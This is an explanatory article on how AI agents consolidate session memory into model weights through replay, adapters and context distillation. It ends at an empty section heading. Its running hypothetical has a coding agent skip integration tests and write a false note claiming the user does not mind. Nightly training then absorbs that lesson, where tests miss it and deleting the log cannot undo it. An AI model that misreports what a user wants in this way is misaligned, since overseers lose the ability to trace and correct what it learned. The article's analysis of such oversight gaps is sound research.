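# Consolidating Episodic Memory into Model Weights in AI Agents That Keep Learning

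## Episodes, weights and the consolidation cycle

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. The model is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on its weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights normally don't change after training ends, so a user can correct an agent every day for a month without changing them.

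Developers can keep an agent's experience for later use in an episodic store or in the model's weights. An episodic store is a record of particular past sessions, held outside the weights as text or other retrievable data. When a task begins, a program searches the store and adds what it finds to the model's context, the text that the model processes at one time. Consolidation changes the weights so that stored experience affects behaviour without a lookup.

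Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, compare the first arrangement to a diary. A lesson written in a diary helps only if the person has a reason to open it at the right page and does so, whereas a lesson they have absorbed is available anywhere. In the paper's notation, the model's output depends on weights θ and context C. If an agent only ever adds to C, its weights in session t are the ones it started with (θ_t = θ_0). Such an agent may still get much better at its job, but it loses that improvement if the store is removed.

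The great advantage of an episodic store is that people can read it. Someone supervising the agent can open the store, find a bad entry and delete it. Nobody can do that with a memory stored as slight changes to a few million weights.

### Why lookup is not always enough

Lookup is cheap and reversible, and Xu and colleagues call it the right choice to ship. But context is finite, and performance can drop well before the limit. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) reports sharp drops that depend on the text's length and the position of the relevant passage. Text also costs money each time the model processes it, whereas experience stored in the weights adds nothing to the prompt. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system in which an agent extracts short guidelines from its own past runs. Sending the full set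 of 191 guidelines at every step raised the number of tokens (the word fragments a model processes) per task by 78%.

Searching the store introduces its own errors. In the IBM logs, the agent learned from mistakes on five different tasks that an interface returns its results in pages, and it recorded the lesson five times. Such copies fill up a search that returns only the ten closest matches, so other useful advice never reaches the model. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* uses the term "functional forgetting" for entries that are still in the store but now rank too low to be retrieved.

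The more interesting complaint concerns patterns that aren't written in any single record. An agent might be able to tell from a hundred logs of failed builds which module is fragile, even if none of the logs contains that fact. Xu and colleagues try to quantify this kind of gap. Suppose a field has k basic concepts and the agent must handle any pair of them, which makes k(k−1)/2 pairs. With retrieval, the agent gets the stored pairs right and reasons about the rest from retrieved examples, with an accuracy of at most ᾱ. To reach an overall accuracy of T, the store must cover at least (T − ᾱ)/(1 − ᾱ) of all pairs. For 100 concepts, with ᾱ at 60% and a target of 90%, that is three quarters of 4,950 pairs, or about 3,700 stored examples. For a suitable learner that picks up the underlying rule, the number of examples needed depends on how complicated the rule is, not on the number of pairs.

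The theorem applies only when ᾱ is below the target, and a strong model often works out the rule from a few examples in its context. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that they ran no comparison on a frontier model with matched computing budgets. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes a broader doubt, common among optimists about current methods, that anyone would need to write anything back into weights if six months of work could fit into the context window.

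### A fast store and a slow learner

The usual template for consolidation comes from neuroscience. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, began with patients such as HM, who had lost large parts of the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. HM could barely form new memories of events. He had also lost memories from the weeks and months before his operation, yet much older ones seemed intact. Animal experiments show a similar pattern. In two studies of rats, hippocampal damage within a day of an experience left performance at chance, while later damage spared much of the memory. Some memories therefore depend on the hippocampus only at first, which raises the question of why the brain uses two stages.

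McClelland and colleagues found their answer in the failures of artificial networks. McCloskey and Cohen had trained a small network on a list of word pairs such as locomotive–dishtowel, then on a second list that paired the same first words with new ones (locomotive–banana). People can still recall more than half of the first list after learning the second. The network lost almost all of the first list before it got anything right on the second. This loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data is called catastrophic forgetting.

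In a second simulation, McClelland and colleagues took a network that had already learned facts about plants and animals and taught it that penguins are birds that swim and cannot fly. When they trained it on penguins alone, it learned quickly but began to treat other animals as flightless swimmers too. Mixing the penguin facts with the old material avoided almost all of this damage, though learning took far longer.

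According to complementary learning systems theory, the brain learns in two stages. The hippocampus quickly stores individual episodes in patterns that overlap little. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, changes slowly and extracts what many experiences have in common. In a process called replay, the hippocampus reactivates old episodes, during sleep and at other times, and each reactivation adjusts the neocortex a little. Machine learning researchers borrowed the term "replay" for training on old or self-generated examples together with new ones.

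*What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) restates why an agent needs both a slow learner and a store of separate episodes. An animal that meets a lion at a watering hole has to avoid the place from then on, but a slow learner would need several more encounters to learn this. Making large weight changes to learn it at once could disturb what the slow system has learned about harmless animals. A store of separate episodes has limited capacity and doesn't capture what the episodes have in common.

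They also revised the theory in two ways that bear on AI agents. First, replay need not sample experience evenly. Rewarding or frightening events may be replayed more often, so that a single aggressive dog is not lost among the many friendly ones, and in post-traumatic stress disorder this process may get out of control. Second, the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits existing knowledge. Rats that had spent weeks learning which flavour signalled which food location in an arena learned two new pairings from one exposure each, and kept them when experimenters removed the hippocampus two days later. These revisions also suggest risks for an agent that trains on its own logs. Whatever process selects the episodes shapes what the weights absorb, and they may absorb a plausible falsehood as easily as a truth.

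*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) draws a close comparison between language models and the brain. It matches in-context learning, where a model uses information in its prompt without changing its weights, to the hippocampus, and fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, to consolidation in sleep. The comparison works well as a list of jobs that some part of the system has to do, but Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, warn against taking it as anatomy. Language models have no lived episodes, and helping with retrieval does not make a component an artificial hippocampus.

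*Position: Hippocampal Explicit Memory Is the Cornerstone for AGI* (2026) disputes the comparison between a language model and the neocortex, which looks like the safer half of the analogy. It places language models closer to implicit memory, the kind behind habits and skills, because they learn only when an error signal drives an update and because irrelevant text in the context easily disrupts their recall of facts. If that is right, training on session logs would produce something more like a habit than a belief, making it harder to find out what the model has learned by asking it. Unlike the contents of a hippocampus, an agent's text logs can be read directly for as long as someone keeps them, which helps engineers.

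### What an update changes

Training works by gradient updates. A program runs the model on an example and computes the loss, a number for how far the model's predictions are from the text they should match. It then works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. This is the gradient. Each weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

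The program repeats this over many examples. The procedure doesn't reserve any weight for a single lesson, so the same weights serve many abilities. This sharing allows a network to generalise but also causes it to forget.

One common way to limit the damage is to freeze the original weights and train a small add-on called an adapter. The standard kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of big matrices, and a single 4096 by 4096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter keeps those weights frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, 4096 by 16 and 16 by 4096. Each thin matrix has 65,536 numbers, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many as in the full matrix. However, the change to the matrix can vary in only 16 independent directions.

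A developer can store, swap or remove the adapter because it is a separate file. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* likens it to a sticky note in a cookbook, and adds that it would take an unwieldy number of notes to produce a motorcycle repair manual. The adapter may not stay separate, either. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, point out that merging successive adapters remains difficult and that low-rank updates can make forgetting worse. The adapter is also hard for a person to read, even though it is small. The file holds 131,072 decimals for that one matrix, and a large model has hundreds of matrices.

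### One cycle, with a false lesson in it

A hypothetical coding agent works for a single user and trains every night on its session logs. On Tuesday it finishes a feature but skips the integration tests, which take forty minutes to run and check that the parts of the program work together. The agent mentions this in its closing summary. The user, minutes away from a demonstration, replies that this is fine. The agent then adds a note to the log saying that the user does not mind skipped integration tests, which is false because on any other day the user minds a great deal.

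A consolidation cycle is one round of collecting episodes, selecting and rewriting them, updating the weights, testing the updated model and putting it into use.

Collection is the easiest part to oversee. The program gathers the day's logs into the episodic store, where a person could read all of them, including the commands, the hurried reply and the note. In practice nobody reads every log, but a search for "integration tests" would find the note along with the context in which it was written.

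Then a model selects the sessions that look instructive and rewrites them as training examples. Tuesday's session qualifies because it ended with a satisfied user, and rewriting it yields perhaps twenty short plain-text examples, each a coding task followed by a good response. None of these examples has to state the lesson. They show tasks that end without an integration run, and they no longer mention the demonstration. Jayaram and colleagues met both problems in the IBM system, although it only rewrites notes. An early version of their merging stage silently dropped the fields that recorded where a lesson came from. They also found that a lesson can recur often and still be false. Many runs had independently produced a guideline that told the agent to stop at the first page shorter than the page limit, but the agent had the limit wrong.

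The update runs gradient steps on the examples, usually with some older data mixed in. A person can read the training settings, the list of input files and a chart of the loss, which falls for the false lesson just as it does for the true ones. The update produces an adapter or a new checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved at one moment. Neither contains a sentence about integration tests that a person could find and read.

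Testing produces a readable record of tasks, answers and scores. If the nightly test set checks only whether the agent's code works, a new version that has stopped running the forty-minute integration suite will score as well as the old one and finish sooner. Only a test that checks whether the agent ran the suite would catch the change, and somebody would have to have thought of writing it.

By Wednesday morning the agent is using the new weights. It skips the integration tests on a payment module, and nothing in its context explains why. A person can see only this behaviour and the version number of the weights. The user searches the store, finds Tuesday's note and deletes it. If the agent only looked things up, that could have solved the problem. Here the deletion doesn't change the weights, so the behaviour continues until a later round of training happens to reverse it. Overnight, it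 has become harder to read what the agent learned, trace a behaviour to its source, undo a lesson, delete a person's data and know whether earlier tests still hold.

The example assumes that one bad session is enough to shift behaviour this cleanly. The actual effect would depend on the learning rate, the number of examples the rewriting makes from that session, and the other data in the training mix.

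### Text consolidation, and what products do in late 2026

Companies sometimes use the language of sleep for text consolidation, which rewrites the notes in the episodic store without changing the model's weights. Anthropic's *Dreams*, the documentation for a feature of its managed agents service, describes one example. A dream takes an existing memory store and between 1 and 100 past session transcripts, runs for minutes to a few hours, and produces a new store. It merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds new insights. It never modifies the input store, so a developer can review the new one and discard it if needed.

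Tuesday's note could do harm here too. If an older entry requires integration tests before every merge, a rule that prefers the latest value might well wrongly keep Tuesday's note instead. But the result would be a false line in a text file, and the previous file would still be intact next to it.

This simple mechanism can improve an agent considerably without changing its weights. Jayaram and colleagues turned 147 past runs into 290 lessons, and those into 191 guidelines. With all the guidelines in context, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 went from completing 79.8% of tasks to 89.3% on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. When they compressed the lessons into twelve rules, the gain shrank to 2.9 points. Most of the benefit came from guidelines that were each based on a single episode, the kind of detail that a slow learner is worst at keeping.

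Most deployed agents also rely on text. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced memory as a public beta and dreaming as a research preview, and the documentation, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, still lists dreaming as a preview. IBM ships its version in the watsonx Orchestrate platform. Some companies do update weights from real use, but they do it by retraining on pooled data. According to Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026), the startup Trajectory adapts open models for each business customer and periodically retrains them on failures seen in use, such as support conversations that an assistant had to hand to a human. Cursor does something similar for its coding tool. Xu and colleagues describe controlled methods for consolidating an agent's own episodes into its weights as still uncommon and experimentally immature.

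## Replay of stored experience alongside older data

If the coding agent's nightly update trained only on that day's sessions, it would probably damage unrelated abilities. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of damage in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, on facts about 200 invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about the authors rose from 53.5% to 83.5%, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by 19.6 points. After the same training, Llama-3-8B lost 21.7 points on a test of following instructions. Training only a LoRA adapter reduced the average drop across four general tests from 9.6 points to 7.4 for Qwen and from 9.0 to 5.3 for Llama.

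Replay is the standard remedy: with older examples in the mix, a change that spoils the old behaviour raises the loss.

### What goes into the mix

The developer first decides what to store. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), each entry in an agent's replay buffer, the store of experience used for training, has four parts: the situation before a step, the agent's output (its written reasoning and a tool call), an evaluation signal such as a test result, and the situation afterwards. In the coding agent's entry for Tuesday, the evaluation signal might be the user's hurried approval, which would mark skipping the tests as a success.

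The simplest sampling rule is to give old examples a fixed share of the training data and pick them at random. *UniMem* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this rule as a baseline, replacing 10% of each new block of training data with earlier samples drawn uniformly. *EVAF* (2026) describes much smaller updates, with up to four new samples and four drawn from all past inputs. At that rate, after a thousand sessions, each one has about a 0.4% chance of appearing in a given update.

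Other rules favour some examples over others. *MSSR* (2026) describes schedules that adjust replay according to validation accuracy or training loss, which improves retention but requires frequent testing. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) lists recent methods that favour verified solutions, problems of a certain difficulty or newer attempts, and notes that none of them prioritises problems the model used to solve and now fails. Prioritising those problems would suit the coding agent well if there were a test for skipped integration runs.

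The update then combines the two losses:

total loss = loss on new examples + λ × loss on replayed examples

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the old examples count. *EVAF* also adds a penalty for moving the adapter's weights away from their starting values. This penalty needs no old data, but it treats every weight as equally important. When Prashant and colleagues tried a similar penalty on Qwen3-4B, the model still lost 5.4 points on the general tests.

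A company that adapts an open model can store its own sessions, but it rarely has the text on which the model was first trained, because most developers keep some or all of that data private. Generated replay replaces the missing text with the model's own output. Before the update, a program freezes a copy of the model, samples text from the copy and uses that text as the old data. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) combines stored and generated data by keeping the old prompts but replacing the stored answers with the model's own new ones, filtered by a reward score.

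### One weight, then two

A model with a single weight w is enough to show what mixing old and new data can and can't do. Its loss is (w − 1)² on the old task and (w − 3)² on the new task. Earlier training has left w at 1, where the old loss is zero. Training on the new task alone moves w to 3, which reduces the new loss to zero but raises the old loss to (3 − 1)² = 4.

With replay and λ = 1, training minimises (w − 3)² + (w − 1)². The slope of this sum, 2(w − 3) + 2(w − 1), is zero at w = 2, so each task ends with a loss of 1. For other values of λ, the minimum is at w = (3 + λ)/(1 + λ). Setting λ to 10 gives w ≈ 1.18, which keeps the old task nearly intact, with a loss of 0.03, but the model learns little of the new task, whose loss is still 3.3. No choice of λ brings both losses to zero, because the old task needs w = 1 and the new task needs w = 3.

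The conflict came from a lack of capacity, and adding a second weight v that affects only the new task removes it. The old loss is still (w − 1)², the new loss becomes (w + v − 3)², and both are zero at w = 1 and v = 2.

Capacity alone doesn't prevent forgetting, though. If training starts from w = 1 and v = 0 and uses only the new task, both weights have the same gradient, so they move together and stop at w = 2 and v = 1, where the old loss is 1. With both weights trainable, training reaches w = 1 and v = 2 only if the total loss includes the old loss. The alternative is to freeze w and train only v. UniMem does roughly this by giving each recurring task its own block of parameters and using a router to choose between them. Xia and colleagues found that UniMem beat the 10% replay baseline on average on a long stream of mixed tasks.

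Separate parameters help only if the input contains something that distinguishes the tasks. For the coding agent, that would be the fact that a demonstration was a few minutes away, but the rewritten examples omit it. Without it, Tuesday's examples and the older sessions in which the agent ran the integration tests look like contradictory answers to the same question, which a bigger model can't resolve. Replaying the older sessions would leave the agent somewhere near w = 2, skipping the tests some of the time.

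### Self-generated replay

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied how old data and capacity affect forgetting in real networks, most of them small. They treat forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data. They attribute it to drift on the pretraining distribution, the range of text the model originally learned from, and argue that a model can learn something new without such drift.

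Their preferred replay loss penalises the drift directly, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old model's predictions and the new model's. At each position in a replayed text, it sums p_old × ln(p_old / p_new) over all possible next tokens, and it is zero when the two sets of predictions agree. Suppose the coding agent gave running the tests a 90% chance and skipping them 10% before an update, and gives each 50% afterwards. If these are the only options, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

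Ordinary next-token training on samples from the old model has the same gradient on average, but it is noisier. Each sample trains the agent towards only one continuation, so in this example one in ten would push it towards skipping the tests.

In their simplest experiment, Marek and colleagues trained a model with two million weights on four tasks, one after another: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. With plain training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as the model learned each new one. When they repeated the sequence with generated replay, forgetting disappeared, even though they had stored no examples.

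A larger test used a model with 205 million weights, trained on 30 billion tokens of general educational text and then fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The KL penalty, with λ at 10, gave the least forgetting, both with real pretraining text and with the model's own samples. In this test, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. Prashant and colleagues found that LoRA forgot somewhat less than full fine-tuning, so its effect on forgetting seems to depend on the set-up.

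The capacity experiments match the arithmetic of the one-weight model. Marek and colleagues took two models with six million weights each, one trained on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000, and fine-tuned both on Spanish with a KL penalty. The first improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, while the second lost some English with every gain in Spanish. They cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, or at most three megabytes for six million weights. Developers often train small models on very large amounts of text because small models are cheap to run, and by this account those models have the least room to store what nightly training adds.

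Lower learning rates also reduced forgetting, but halving the rate roughly doubled the number of steps needed to reach the same result. With replay, Marek and colleagues could use a high rate and still avoid most of the damage. Prashant and colleagues propose a schedule called FINCH that needs no old data. It makes the learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the current loss, so the steps are smallest when the model is furthest from its target. On the invented authors, Qwen3-4B reached 83.3% with no average drop on the general tests, while Llama-3-8B dropped 1.2 points. FINCH looks like a useful precaution that takes little compute, but it can't help with Tuesday's false lesson because it has no old sessions to set against the new ones.

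Generated replay is harder with chat models because developers train them to answer prompts, and nobody has a representative set of prompts for everything a model knows. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a text, and it generated varied samples, including the title of a clinical trial, a passage about Cinderella and some Python code. They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. A KL penalty on the generated text almost eliminated the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. The penalty worked equally well on text from the training data of another model, OLMo 3. Ordinary next-token training on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model was learning a second unfamiliar body of text.

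This Verilog test was the only one at the scale of a billion weights. Most of the others used models with at most 46 million weights, and most involved a single new task, but an agent that trains every night goes through 365 updates a year. Replay text sampled from a bare opening marker will also probably include plenty of Python and very little about one user's payment module, so it should protect general knowledge better than it protects what the agent learned about its user last month.

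### Extra capacity and dreams

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, build both replay and spare capacity into the model itself. Their model contains a chain of blocks that update at different frequencies. A fast block might change every 1,000 steps and the next one every 10,000. Fast blocks pick up recent material and soon overwrite it, while slow ones keep what they have for longer. Before a fast block changes, a "sleep" phase copies its knowledge into the next slower block:

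1. The program computes the fast block's next update without applying it.
2. It activates a small set of new low-rank parameters, called an expert, in the slower block.
3. It treats the model as it was before the update as the teacher, and the model with the update and the new expert as the student. It trains only the new expert, until the student behaves like the teacher.
4. It applies the update, clears the experts that earlier sleep phases had added to the fast block, and starts using the new one.

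Behrouz and colleagues call step 3 Knowledge Seeding. It is an upward distillation because the student has more active parameters than its teacher, whereas distillation usually moves knowledge from a large model into a smaller one. In the two-weight example, w stays frozen and training adjusts only v. The training text comes from the model rather than from logs. One part of the objective compares the two models' predictions on text the student wrote (on-policy distillation). For the other part, the student continues the beginning of a text by the teacher and is rewarded for matching the teacher's continuation in meaning and wording.

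In a second phase, Dreaming, the model writes synthetic examples based on the new material. As it writes, the program also switches on a randomly chosen expert to bring in knowledge that seems unrelated. The program keeps the examples that score highest on a measure derived from their gradients, plus a few random ones for variety. It then fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each example and rewards the model if the copy does better on a test task, so the model learns to write examples that are good to train on. The phase extends SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training data.

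Dreaming accounts for most of the gain in learning facts. In one experiment, the model had to answer questions about a passage from the SQuAD dataset without seeing the passage. The base model got 31.9% right, and fine-tuning on the passage alone raised this to 33.4%. SEAL scored 46.7% and the full sleep method 48.9%, but removing Dreaming lowered the sleep method's score to 35.7%. When the model absorbed 200 passages in one run, the full method scored 46.2% and SEAL 43.2%.

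On ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the method succeeded 80% of the time and SEAL 72.5%. That difference is only three attempts out of forty, because the test had eight puzzles and the model made five attempts at each. The puzzles were chosen after filtering out ones that were unsolvable in standard set-ups.

The most relevant test of the consolidation phase had the model learn to translate two languages absent from its pretraining, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied on in-context learning did much worse than when it learned each language alone. With three consolidation stages, the model came close to its single-language scores. Ordinary fine-tuning caused catastrophic forgetting of at least one of the languages.

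The new parameters seem to add little on other tasks. On the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, the method raised Qwen3-8B's score from 73.8% to 79.2%, and a version without the new parameters reached 78.2%. The difference between the two versions was similar on two other contests. Perhaps the model already had enough spare capacity for this material, which would fit the findings of Marek and colleagues. The method takes about four times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning for the same number of steps, but ordinary fine-tuning took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to match its mathematics scores.

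### Replay on an agent's own sessions

The sleep experiments covered translation, classification, question answering and puzzles. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested replay on an agent's own actions while in use. The agent, built on Qwen3-8B, had to obey standing instructions with several complicated rules while an attacker model tried, over a long conversation, to make it break them. The attacker adapted as the agent improved. Before training, the agent followed its rules 54.3% of the time without the attacker and 27.2% with it.

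The agent attempted 100 scenarios once each, in five groups of 20. After every session, the system stored the conversation and a score in a buffer. A separate process drew sessions from the buffer at random, used them to update a LoRA adapter, and loaded the adapter into the running agent. The process used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its own attempts score.

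Putting examples from earlier scenarios into the context didn't help, and the agent finished at 24.1%, slightly below where it began. Two standard training algorithms reached 43.9% and 49.0%. The best result, 75.2%, came from an algorithm that also learns from written feedback. Fallah and colleagues measured forgetting as the drop from the agent's best score on earlier groups of scenarios to its final score on them. The drop was 4.2 points for the best algorithm and 8.9 for examples in context.

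They also varied how many updates a session could stay in the buffer for. With one of the standard algorithms, results improved as the limit rose from 1 to 5 and then 25, but training became unstable at 50. That algorithm corrects for the stored sessions having come from earlier versions of the weights by comparing how likely the old and new versions are to produce the same output, and the correction becomes unreliable as the versions drift apart. The algorithm that used written feedback still worked at 50. An agent that learns this way can't simply keep replaying last month's sessions, whereas a KL penalty on old text can be used however old the text is.

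The study is small, and its forgetting score covers only these 100 scenarios, not the agent's general abilities. Unlike the buffer in the one-weight example, the study's buffer is mainly meant to get more learning out of each new session, and any protection for older skills is a by-product.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENGRAM*, trained adapters on agents' action records from simulated households, web shops and a survival game. Their design includes an archive for replay, but it was empty in the main experiments, which trained on a single batch, so the gains they report are not evidence for or against replay.

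### The record that each kind of replay leaves

Stored replay keeps the original sessions, so while a session is in the buffer, a person can open it and see, for example, a hurried reply and the demonstration that explains it. Each record in ENGRAM includes its task, actions, outcome, source and episode, so someone could trace a training example back to its original session. The buffer in CLaaS is much less useful for this because it discards a session after a set number of updates.

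When a system keeps old prompts and generates new answers to them, only the prompt in each example is original. For instance, a request from March to migrate a database would be replayed as the user typed it, but with an answer generated by the agent's current weights. That answer might not include an integration run, and nothing in the text would show that the agent had done something else in March.

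Generated replay adds examples that correspond to no real event. Marek and colleagues needed no stored data, but if saved, the generated text would include descriptions of clinical trials that nobody ran. Such examples could harm the coding agent. Suppose Wednesday night's update takes its replay text from a frozen copy of Wednesday's weights, which have already absorbed the false lesson. Some of that text might describe an agent that closes a ticket without running the integration tests and a user who thanks it. Deleting Tuesday's log would not remove this invented example, and a search for its source would find nothing. A KL penalty computed against the same copy would also penalize any move away from the false lesson.

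Taking the samples from the model as it was before any nightly training avoids this problem. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of this approach that combined part of the base model's real training data with text generated by the unmodified base model, Nemotron 3 Super. For the coding agent, however, replay would no longer protect the true lessons of earlier nights. The training file would also mix real and generated examples, and a person auditing it later may be unable to tell them apart unless the program labels each one when creating it.

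## Context distillation of notes and experience

Context distillation uses a frozen copy of the model, as generated replay does, but to teach the model something new rather than to preserve what it already does. The copy is the teacher, and its context contains extra text, such as notes on past sessions. The student starts with the same weights but doesn't get the text. Training adjusts the student until it responds as the teacher does, and a developer can then drop the notes from the prompt and keep much of their effect. In the coding agent's nightly update, the teacher would get the task and Tuesday's note, and the student would get only the task.

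Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced the method to avoid the cost of a long prompt. Fine-tuning on the prompt itself would be simpler, but it has a different effect. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its context predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list doesn't expect 64 at the start of a new text, though it continues the count if somebody begins one. In the same way, fine-tuning on Tuesday's note would probably make the agent likelier to write such notes, whereas context distillation would make it act as if it had just read one. The loss is

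loss = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where C is the prompt, p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the model in training and X is text from a large general collection. The prompt consisted of fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many tests, though human raters preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time. Askell and colleagues suggested repeating the process, which they compared to loading a model with a long-term memory.

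*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) extended the method to task instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. The developer supplies task inputs, a detailed prompt for the teacher, a minimal one for the student, and a rule that extracts the final answer from the teacher's output. On ten language tasks, the student's score for overlap with reference answers rose from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher. The extraction rule can discard the teacher's reasoning, which matters to an overseer. Snell and colleagues used it to train a model to add eight-digit numbers without writing out the steps.

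They also tried to overwrite a lesson. They taught a student to link four numbered labels to four tasks, then shuffled the links and distilled again. When each label appeared only with its own task's usual inputs, the student scored 68% with the right label and 61% with the wrong one, so it was mostly ignoring the labels and relying on the type of input. When every label appeared with every type of input, the scores were 70% and 16%. A correction to the coding agent could fail in the same way. If all the corrective examples involve the payment module, the agent may learn to run the integration tests only there.

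### Whose answers to train on

Snell and colleagues trained the student on answers that the teacher wrote. Each token a language model writes depends on the ones before it, so these examples cover only situations that the teacher reached. In use, the student has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. Suppose the teacher has a note to reset a test database first, and it always does. Every training example then continues from a clean database, so if the student skips the reset even once, it is in a situation that no example covers. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and it gets worse over long tasks.

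On-Policy Context Distillation (OPCD), from Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, trains on the student's answers instead. One training step goes as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of inputs x, together with the notes c.
2. The student writes a complete answer y to each input, without the notes.
3. The program runs the teacher on the notes, the input and the student's answer. The teacher writes nothing, but at each position in the answer it gives a probability for every possible next token.
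4. At each position, the program computes the reverse KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's, then averages over the answer.
5. A gradient update changes the student's weights to lower that average.

In symbols, training minimises

L(θ) = E [ (1/|y|) Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_teacher(· | c, x, y_<t) ) ]

Here π_θ is the student, |y| is the length of the answer in tokens, y_<t is the part of the answer before position t, and E is the average over inputs and over the student's answers. Only the teacher receives the notes c. In practice, the program compares only the 256 tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability. The teacher stays frozen by default. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a student with a frozen teacher reached 53.9%, while one whose teacher changed along with it reached 18.8%.

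KL divergence isn't symmetric, so its direction affects what the student learns. Suppose a coding agent can run the tests or skip them. The student gives "run the tests" a probability of 0.3, while the teacher, which has an accurate note about this user's preferences, gives it 0.9.

reverse KL = 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) ≈ −0.33 + 1.36 = 1.03 nats

forward KL = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7) ≈ 0.99 − 0.19 = 0.79 nats

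A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. Reverse KL weights each option by the student's probability, so nearly all of the penalty comes from skipping the tests, which the student does often and the teacher rarely. Forward KL weights each option by the teacher's probability, so it mainly penalises the student for running the tests too rarely. Both are zero only when the student also runs the tests with probability 0.9.

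The difference matters more when there are many good continuations and the student can't learn them all. Under reverse KL, the student can concentrate on a few that the teacher rates as likely. Forward KL pushes it to cover everything the teacher might generate, and Ye and colleagues argue that this causes hallucinations in models too small to do so. Askell and colleagues used forward KL, as did Marek and colleagues in their replay penalty.

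### From solved problems to weights

Ye and colleagues used OPCD to consolidate a model's own experience in three stages. In the extraction stage, the model solves a problem and then writes lessons from its solution, without being told whether the solution was right. The model is told to write general insights rather than details from the particular interaction. In the accumulation stage, a program joins the lessons from several problems into one set of notes, up to 16,384 tokens long for mathematics. Typical entries include the rule that a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9, and a recommended formula for the area of a polygon. The consolidation stage runs OPCD for 50 steps on other problems, with 128 problems in each batch.

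Extracting lessons from solutions to earlier problems was essential. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on validation problems rose from 75.1% to 77.4% with the lessons in its context, but fell to 70.5% with the raw solutions instead.

In the unfiltered setting, the experimenters picked sets of notes at random. In the filtered setting, they tested each candidate set on validation problems or games and kept the one that scored best. The table gives the percentage of problems solved or games won. Frozen Lake is a small grid game in which the player must reach a goal without falling into a hole.

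| Model and task | Notes | Base model | Notes in context | Distilled from teacher's answers | OPCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | unfiltered | 75.0 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | unfiltered | 6.3 | 20.2 | 22.9 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | filtered | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | filtered | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | filtered | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |

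To check for forgetting, Ye and colleagues also tested the models on IF-Eval, a set of prompts with precise formatting instructions. OPCD lowered scores by at most 0.6 points, while distillation from the teacher's answers lowered them by up to 2.2.

OPCD's 1.2-point lead in the first row is about what chance alone could produce on 1,000 questions, and the Frozen Lake result varied by 6.4 points between sets of notes. Ye and colleagues also saved a checkpoint every two steps and reported the one with the highest test accuracy, which favours trained models over a model that only has the notes in its context. Although some margins are small, the four methods rank in the same order in every row, which is harder to attribute to chance.

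### What the notes leave out

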